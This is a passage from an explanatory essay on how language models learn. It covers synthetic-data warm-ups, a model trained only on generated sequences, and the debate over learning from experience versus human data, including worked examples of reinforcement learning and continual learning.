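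The warm-up also didn't help with every collection of text. With one that contained many academic papers, it made no difference to a model with 3 billion weights and slightly lowered the score of one with 1 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues couldn't explain this, but they ruled out a higher share of mathematics as the cause, because raising that share in Marin from 1.3% to 17% left the gain almost unchanged. Removing all the web text, which left only code and mathematics, cut the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2.

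### Grammar or looking back?

Hu and colleagues argued that a model learns something like grammar from brackets. Sentences also have parts that open and must later close. In "the dog that chased the cat is hungry", "the dog" opens a clause that "is hungry" completes. If brackets did give models a prior for grammar, that prior would be a designed substitute for some of what Chomsky thought was innate in children.

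Yamaguchi and colleagues found little sign of this. They used BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. The warm-up improved the BLiMP score by more than the normal fluctuation between checkpoints in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text. By the same standard, the average benchmark score improved in ten of the 12.

Another test measured how well a model predicts a passage in which a list of nouns appears twice. The warm-up helped in all 12 combinations, and the gain was stable in seven. The largest benchmark gains were also on tasks that depend on earlier text, such as guessing the last word of a passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that training on brackets teaches models to find things far back in a sequence.

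They then compared generators using models with 3 billion weights. Neural cellular automata, which require a model to look up the same place in the previous grid, raised the average score by 1.2 points, about as much as brackets did. The task of removing duplicate numbers lowered it by 7.2 points. They think this is because the model only has to record which numbers have appeared, not search for a particular position.

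That explanation is doubtful, because to continue "7 3 7 9 3 | 7 3", a model has to search for a particular position: it must find its place in the original list and skip to the next new number. At least half of each sequence is the original list, and if its numbers are random, no model can learn to predict them, which may be why the task failed.

The repeated runs also raise doubts about the retrieval account. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight model on Marin three times with different random starting points. The benchmark gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the noun-list score got slightly worse in one of the runs that gained 1.9. Better retrieval may be part of the explanation, but the gain in that run occurred without it, at least as this test measures retrieval.

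### Spending the same computation on text

Even if a warm-up helps, training on more text might help more. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) gives each model a fixed amount of computation and varies the share spent on generated data from 0% to 10%. It tests brackets, neural cellular automata and the paper's own generator, which produces declarations of made-up names with made-up values, such as "declare r Q S T", and later references to them, such as "reference r Q S T".

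They tried this in three situations:

- Text was scarce. There were only 100 million tokens, and the alternative to a warm-up was to read them again.
- Text was plentiful, and the researchers chose the best model size for each amount of computation.
- A model with 881 million weights trained for much longer than usual, on 50 billion tokens.

Training first on generated data never led to better predictions of text than using all the computation on text, even when text was scarce and a substitute should have been most useful. The differences were small, however. With plentiful text and the largest compute budget, the error was 0.8733 bits per byte without a warm-up and 0.8765 when 5% of the computation was used for a warm-up on automata. Some benchmark scores rose with the smallest budget, but they rose about as much when the warm-up used ordinary web text.

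Stern and colleagues also repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, using a model with 400 million weights and about 9 billion tokens of text. At first they got a similar result, with the automata lowering perplexity by 5.4%. They then changed the model's initial embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the network. These numbers are random before training, and Stern and colleagues reduced their typical size from about 1 to about 0.02.

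If the ordinary model's original perplexity counts as 100, the results were roughly these:

| Starting size of the embedding numbers | No warm-up | Automaton warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
| About 0.02 | 91 | 91 |

Changing one setting, which took no extra computation, therefore helped the ordinary model more than the automata had. With the new setting, warming up on automata added nothing. Stern and colleagues didn't search again for the best number of automaton tokens after the change, so a better-tuned warm-up might still have helped a little. But much of the original gain seems to have come from fixing a poor starting point, not from anything the model learned about patterns from the automata.

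Generated data did help when it was added to a small amount of text instead of replacing some of it. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, a model with 336 million weights did better after a warm-up on brackets or automata, even when its initial weights were well chosen. With a billion tokens, the advantage persisted under two schemes for setting the initial weights but disappeared under the one that gave the lowest error, which sets the scale of each layer's weights based on its width. So designed data can supply a useful prior, but about a billion tokens of text can replace it.

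### What happens to the lesson afterwards

Stern and colleagues tracked how well models could still predict the generated sequences once training on text began. The models got worse immediately, another case of catastrophic forgetting. This doesn't by itself prove that the prior disappeared, since a model might lose the ability to predict brackets but keep a general tendency to look back at earlier tokens.

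They answer this objection with a warm-up on computer code. Code contains English comments and variable names, so a model keeps seeing many of the same tokens when it moves on to ordinary text. The model still got worse at predicting code, which suggests that training on text overwrites more than a list of unused symbols.

When the researchers instead made generated data 5% of every batch throughout training, the models kept improving on that data but didn't become significantly better at predicting text. Forgetting therefore can't be the whole reason that the generated data helped so little.

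### Why the two tests disagree

Different measures explain only part of the conflict between the studies. Yamaguchi and colleagues report benchmark scores and don't claim better text prediction, which was Stern and colleagues' main measure. A model could get better at finding information from earlier in a text without much change in its average prediction error. But Stern and colleagues also ran benchmarks, and these mostly showed no gain.

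The extra computation in Yamaguchi and colleagues' warm-up probably explains little of its benefit. The warm-up added about 5% to their standard training and 1% to their longest run. On Marin, the ordinary 3-billion-weight model gained 1.2 points between 63 and 84 billion tokens, or about 0.06 points per billion. The warmed-up model was 1.3 to 1.5 points ahead at that stage, far more than the ordinary model would have gained by training on text for the warm-up's billion tokens.

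Their comparison with extra text is less reliable because they trained on that text in a separate phase and then reset the optimizer, the part of the training program that uses past errors to decide how far to move each weight. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset increased the final error when both phases used ordinary text. Lee and colleagues ran their text warm-up the same way, which may be why coloured grids seemed to work better than English.

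Model size doesn't explain the difference in results well. Stern and colleagues' models all had fewer than a billion weights, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found gains at 500 million. The two groups used different optimizers, tokenizers and network designs. Yamaguchi and colleagues wrote their brackets as numbers in the ordinary text vocabulary and carried over the whole network, whereas Stern and colleagues replaced the embeddings after the synthetic phase. Stern and colleagues mention another recent study that reproduced the original gain from brackets but found that whether it appeared depended on the tokenizer, the model size and the language.

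The starting weights are the most likely cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one scheme for setting them throughout, so their results can't show whether a better one would have closed the gap, as it did in the repeat of Lee and colleagues' experiment. Training the same 3-billion-weight models from several starting schemes and scoring them on the same benchmarks could settle this. Until then, a gain of a point or two in larger models is plausible but unconfirmed. Either way, the model still needs billions of tokens of text.

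### A model that never trained on language

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich went further and used no text in training. Their Prior-Fitted Language Model is a transformer with about 300 million weights, trained on 150 billion bytes of generated data. It takes in and produces bytes, the groups of eight binary digits in which computers store text, so it can process text in any script.

Each training sequence comes from a different made-up "language". The generator is a recurrent structural causal model, a set of numbers that fixed equations repeatedly update based on one another's values. A much simpler version has three numbers, A, B and C, each either + or −. At every step, A takes B's old value, B takes C's, and C takes the opposite of A's. Only A and B are visible, and each combination of the two has a letter.

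| Step | A | B | C (hidden) | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | d |
| 2 | + | − | − | c |
| 3 | − | − | − | a |
| 4 | − | − | + | a |
| 5 | − | + | + | b |
| 6 | + | + | + | d |

The pattern then repeats, giving "dcaabddcaabd…". The letter after an "a" can be "a" or "b", depending on the hidden value of C. A reader can tell which by checking whether the letter before that "a" was "c" or "a". So even in this tiny language, using more than the latest letter helps a reader predict the next one.

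The real generator uses between 8 and 32 numbers, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Each depends on several others through a randomly chosen type of equation, such as a weighted sum, a decision tree or a small neural network, usually with a little random noise added. Eight of the numbers are visible, and each gives one binary digit of the next byte, depending on whether it is high or low. Some numbers change only every 2, 4 or 8 steps, or as rarely as every 64, so distant parts of a sequence depend on each other.

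### Working out the language from the prompt

Since no language appears twice, memorizing one is useless. The best strategy is to use the bytes so far to work out which languages could have produced them, and predict accordingly. In mathematical terms:

*p*(next | so far) = ∫ *p*(next | so far, *ℓ*) × *p*(*ℓ* | so far) d*ℓ*

Here *ℓ* is a possible language. The integral adds up the predictions of all the languages, each weighted by its probability given the bytes so far. That probability is proportional to how often the generator produces the language, multiplied by the probability of those bytes under that language.

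Suppose there are only two languages, and they are equally common. In one, the letters alternate between "a" and "b" but break the pattern 10% of the time. In the other, the letters are random. Before seeing any evidence, a reader should give the next letter a 70% chance of fitting the pattern, the average of 90% and 50%. Suppose the next four letters all fit. The probability of this is 0.9^4, or 0.656, in the alternating language and 0.5^4, or 0.0625, in the random one. The probability that the reader is seeing the alternating language therefore rises to 91%, and the chance that the next letter will fit rises to about 87%.

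This is the same idea as Solomonoff induction, with a narrower set of hypotheses. The formula gives the lowest possible average error on the generated data, so training pushes the network towards it, even though nobody programmed the network to carry out the calculation. The network can only approximate the formula, because it could never evaluate every language separately.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. At first it did no better than guessing. It assigned the correct byte a probability of 1 in 256, which is a loss of 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of one language, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, or typical probabilities of about 54% and 19%. These figures can't be used to rank the languages, because an English letter takes one byte and a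 Chinese character about three.

The model could also learn patterns unrelated to language. Given "2, 3, 4, …", it learned to continue counting. Given 8,192 examples of which of two three-digit numbers was larger, it was right 97% of the time when one was half the other, but only 68% when they were close. Children and adults also find close numbers harder to compare, and psychologists treat this as a sign of an approximate number sense. The model had no built-in idea of number but showed the same pattern, so the pattern alone isn't good evidence that such a sense is innate.

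The model never did better than chance on the binary digits of pi, because a learner with this prior can learn nothing from the digits about the short program that generates them.

The model also predicted source code, molecules, proteins, DNA, music and speech better than three standard methods did. One of these was PPMd, a hand-written compression program that learns from the file it is given. On source code, PPMd needed 1.82 bits per byte and the model needed 1.54. In these tests, a learning method that came from training on designed data beat one that people wrote directly.

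### Where the language came from

The model's main limitation is how much it can read. A million bytes is about 200,000 English words, and Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that its predictions at that point are worse than those of modern language models. As a rough comparison, Stern and colleagues' fairly small models, trained on text, reached about 0.87 bits per byte on English web pages. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also didn't compare their model with PPMd, an ordinary compression program, on Wikipedia, so it is unclear how much better their model is at predicting language.

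Predicting bytes is also a much more limited ability than using a language. The tests don't show that the model could answer a question about the articles, and it would need the whole million bytes in its prompt again for each new use.

Real language also influenced the design, even though the training data contained none. The two researchers chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting model predicted natural language, much as Liao and Gu studied puzzles before deciding what to build into their network. But the generator's settings, such as the range for the number of nodes, fit in a table of only 12 rows. So few settings could convey a general idea of how language-like sequences behave, but not a vocabulary or the grammar of Hindi.

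So people designed the conditions for an ability to learn, and training on generated data produced that ability. The model's English came from the text in the prompt, and without the prompt it knows none. Better generators might reduce the amount of text a learner needs, roughly as an innate prior does for a child. They can't remove the need for text, because a random system of equations doesn't contain facts such as the Hungarian word for "dog".

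Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest using their method where data is scarce, such as on undeciphered scripts or animal communication. A model might learn to predict the next sign on a clay tablet very well. Predicting the signs alone wouldn't show what they refer to, because the people who wrote them knew things about their world that the tablets may not record.

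## Must a system learn from its own actions, or is human data enough?

Generated sequences can't supply facts about the world, so a machine must get those facts from human records or discover them itself. Many researchers who agree that intelligence must be learned disagree about how capable a machine can become by learning from such records. In this section, "experience" means that a system acts in an environment and observes the results. Text and video that people have recorded count as human data.

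### The case against imitation

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), argue that a system trained to imitate people can become competent at much of what people do, but can't discover what nobody knows yet. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and more writing from the same period wouldn't have helped. People moved beyond such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same.

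They propose four changes. For a machine that teaches Spanish, these might mean:

1. It works with a student for months or years and keeps adapting, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
2. It can act and observe through other channels besides conversation, for example by running software.
3. Its reward comes from consequences, such as the student's exam results, instead of an expert's opinion of the lesson.
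4. It learns to predict what its actions will cause. Before setting a month of grammar drills, it estimates how they would affect the student's results.

Their claim about a ceiling depends mostly on what the reward measures. If an expert rates a cake recipe before anyone bakes it, the system can only learn to please the expert. If people report how the cake tasted, the system can find a good recipe that the expert would have rejected.

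Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said language models predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and have no goal in the world because predicting the next word doesn't influence which word comes next. Without a goal, he argued, no answer is right or wrong, so human text can't even serve as prior knowledge. He also said the models don't learn while being used, since an unexpected reply doesn't change them.

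The contrast between words and events is overstated, because text records many consequences. A model that predicts the error message after a faulty program is predicting what happened. After training a model on text, developers also use reinforcement learning, which does give it a goal. When Patel pointed to models with gold-medal scores in mathematics, Sutton agreed that finding a proof is a goal, but said that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. His objection that models don't learn while in use is harder to answer, because developers normally freeze a model's weights after training.

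Sutton also claimed that supervised learning, which relies on examples of correct answers, doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild replies that such learning needs only a signal of how wrong a guess was, which doesn't have to come from a person. For example, AlphaZero's network learned to copy the moves its own search selected. The two sides therefore disagree more about where a learner's targets should come from than about how it should learn from them.

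A system that only imitates people can sometimes outperform them. If three experts are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. But averaging only removes mistakes that the experts don't share, so it wouldn't have corrected the system trained on ancient physics.

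### Starting from nothing

Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. The company plans to use reinforcement learning to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data, according to Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026). Investors valued the company at $5.1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the computer-discovered learning rule described earlier, will run its reinforcement learning.

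Silver's reason is partly scientific. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) quotes him as saying that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself. That is a good reason to try starting without human knowledge, but it doesn't show that this is the best way to build a capable system.

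AlphaZero is the best evidence for the plan, but Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems like it never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems. Their main recent example, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more. This shows that a system can go well beyond its human data, but not that it could have succeeded without it.

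Learning from real experience can also be expensive. At a panel that Harris describes, the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad suggested that a machine could learn to control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, but that a mistake could melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that trial and error works well when trials are fast and almost free. Silver agreed that trial and error suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones.

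Mistakes in a simulator do little harm, but Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab, think simulation is the wrong approach. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, a system that starts without human data has to gather much of its knowledge from the real world, in real time.

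### LeCun's alternative

LeCun also doubts that language models are enough, but he wants machines to learn mostly by watching. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion to develop technology that can navigate the real world better than products like ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

He has long advocated a method called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers called a representation. A second encoder does the same for a hidden part, such as the next few frames. A third network, the predictor, predicts the second representation from the first, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual representations.

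Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. The ball covers 100 pixels, and flickering leaves cover 9,900, each randomly dark (0) or light (1). A model that has to predict every pixel can do no better than guess 0.5 for each leaf pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 2,475 across all the leaves. Getting the whole ball wrong would add at most 100, less than 4% of the total error. A JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the ball's position, which it can predict.

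But the encoders could also leave out everything by turning every video into the same list of numbers. The predictor would then always be right, and the system would have learned nothing. One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly changing average of the first. Another is to penalize the system when its representations of different videos are too similar.

In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which had learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Researchers then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, including the arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements. It starts on the sequence that should end closest to the goal, then looks again and replans. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it managed to pick up and place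 unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time.

In March 2026 LeCun and colleagues described LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and predictor together from raw images. It has only about 15 million weights and trains on one graphics card, though its tests were fairly simple control tasks.

V-JEPA 2 shows that watching video can greatly reduce how much a robot needs to learn from its own actions. It doesn't show that a machine can do without human data, because people filmed the videos and chose where to point the camera. It also doesn't show that LeCun's method is necessary, since Claude Fable 5.2, described earlier, can also control a simulated robot.

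Sutton, too, wants a machine to have a model of the world, and he told Patel that it should learn this model from everything it senses, not only from rewards. But he wants it to learn by acting. Acting helps it tell causes from correlations. Videos show open umbrellas and rain together, but someone who opens an umbrella on a dry day finds out that umbrellas don't cause rain.

### What human data saves

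Patel defends human data as a starting point. A model that has learned from text already gets some answers right, so reinforcement learning has correct answers to reinforce. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the only correct answer to a question is five tokens long. Random output would be right about once in 3 × 10^23 attempts, while a model trained on text might be right once in a hundred.

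AlphaZero could start with random moves because one side usually wins a game, however badly both play, and it always had an opponent at its own level. Most tasks don't give a beginner such frequent feedback. A program made of random characters will almost never pass a test, so its author gets no hint about what to improve.

Human text also provides more feedback. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1 in 16, seeing that token provides four bits of information, so a thousand such tokens provide 4,000 bits. If the model instead writes a thousand tokens and learns only whether its answer was right, it gets at most one bit. Turing made the same point about rewards and punishments. Sutton replies that an acting system also learns from all its other observations. That works well for a robot with a camera, but much less well for a model that is told only whether its answer was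 right.

People rely on one another's experience as well. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so the young have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepts this but calls it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He may be right about how brains learn, but his view is less convincing as an account of what people know, because people can inherit methods, such as how to make semiconductors, that a squirrel can't.

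Sutton's strongest answer is historical. He says that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but in practice always has been, because researchers become locked into it. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo Master supports him. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, which run out but weren't a dead end.

### How a correct answer changes a model

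Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems whose solutions a program can verify, such as sums or code with tests. Suppose the problem is 74 − 38 and the model knows two methods. One borrows correctly and gives 36. The other takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column and gives 44. The model uses the correct method with probability *p*, which depends on one weight, *θ*:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−*θ*)

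At first *θ* is −1.10, so *p* is 25%. One update has four steps:

1. The model answers eight times. Two answers are 36 and six are 44.
2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average is 0.25.
3. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average, which is +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.
4. Raising *θ* slightly increases the logarithm of a correct answer's probability at a rate of 1 − *p*, or 0.75, and changes that of a wrong one at a rate of −*p*, or −0.25. Training multiplies each answer's score by its rate and averages the results: (2 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25 × 0.25)/8 = 0.1875.

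With a step size of 1, *θ* rises to −0.91 and *p* to 28.7%. If later batches contain right and wrong answers in proportion to *p*, the fifth update brings *p* to about 50%, though nobody has shown the model how to borrow. But if all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and nothing changes. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts would get a batch of eight with at least one right answer less than 1% of the time.

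In this simple version, every step of a long solution gets the same score, so a lucky answer also reinforces bad reasoning. Sutton's remedy is temporal difference learning, in which the system keeps estimating its final result. If capturing a piece in chess raises its estimated chance of winning from 50% to 70%, that rise reinforces the capture immediately. He told Patel that the same principle could guide someone through ten years of building a company.

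### New abilities or better odds?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a language model mainly by rewarding correct answers, without a prior training phase on worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning could do alone.

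A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that the model has learned something new, or that it more often uses what it already knew. Suppose that on a test of 100 problems, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90 problems and never solves the other ten. After training, it solves 70 of those 90 every time and never solves any of the others. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 4.5% to 70%. But with 200 attempts per problem, the original model would solve almost all of the 90, while the trained model would still solve only 70. Training has made the model more reliable, but on fewer problems.

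In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. Luck could explain some of the original models' advantage in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Luck is a much less likely explanation in programming, where the programs have to pass tests.

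Other experiments found new abilities. In May 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of problems. It then solved some tasks that the original model had failed however many attempts it got. Later that year Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of functions that change strings of letters, then rewarded it for applying two in a row correctly. It learned to combine more than two, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct answers to the same problems didn't have this effect.

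In December 2025 Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue controlled everything their models learned before reinforcement learning. They found that reinforcement learning added abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the model and its earlier training had covered some of the necessary basics. This fits the worked example, where the model improved only because it already borrowed correctly some of the time.

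A higher score may also have little to do with the rewards. In June 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a model from Alibaba's Qwen series random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Other model families didn't benefit in the same way. Experiments that use only Qwen models may therefore reveal more about those models' earlier training than about reinforcement learning.

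The claim that reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable can also be too broad to be useful. AlphaZero's untrained network could have played any of its later games by astronomical luck, but that doesn't mean it already knew how to play. A model that would need 10^20 attempts to solve a problem can't solve it in practice, so training that lets it solve the problem routinely has added an ability.

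This evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. An automatic checker can run a program in seconds, for example, but it can't assess the quality of a novel. The Decoder noted in 2025 that models trained to reason this way were much better at mathematics, but not necessarily at creative tasks or factual knowledge.

### Learning after deployment

Sutton argues that no training can prepare a system for every workplace, because the world is too big. A new employee has to learn what particular clients like, and Sutton thinks a machine should store such knowledge in its weights. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new things erases older knowledge. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested its older knowledge. Its score on that test fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, and by 71% when they used a common method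 that trains a small set of added weights. It fell by 11% when they changed only the few entries in a memory layer that were most specific to the new facts.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reported a different approach in January 2026. They put a demonstration of a task in a model's prompt, then trained the same model to respond that way without the demonstration. In their tests, one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones, though a person learns far more skills in years at work. The method turns in-context learning into a lasting change to the weights, which is close to what Sutton says language models lack.

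Sequoia Capital reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets old tasks as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The best-known evidence for the algorithm concerns a network's ability to learn new tasks, which it can keep while still forgetting old ones. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one case, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, because the network was losing its ability to learn. Continual backprop prevented this by regularly giving a few little-used units new random weights.

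Some products already learn from use. Cursor, a programming tool, suggests a user's next edit. In September 2025 the company said it was retraining the model behind this feature several times a day, based on whether users accepted its suggestions. The reward was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making none, so a suggestion raised the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance was above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The model's reward comes from the consequences of its actions, as Silver and Sutton recommend, but it learns only one narrow skill, and every user gets the same updated model.

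Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues let a language model keep learning while it worked on a single hard problem. In January 2026 they reported that it had beaten the best known results on several such problems, including a program for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as earlier ones. The model started with human data and surpassed the best human solutions by testing its own. That is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that language models are the wrong place to start. However, each round of training was meant to solve one problem, not to make the model better at others.

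A system that learned continually in many workplaces would also need a way to combine what its copies had learned. Sutton sees copying as a great advantage of machines, because one machine can pass on what it learns, whereas every child has to start again. But he warned Patel that knowledge from another copy might contain something like a virus, or change the receiving system beyond recognition.
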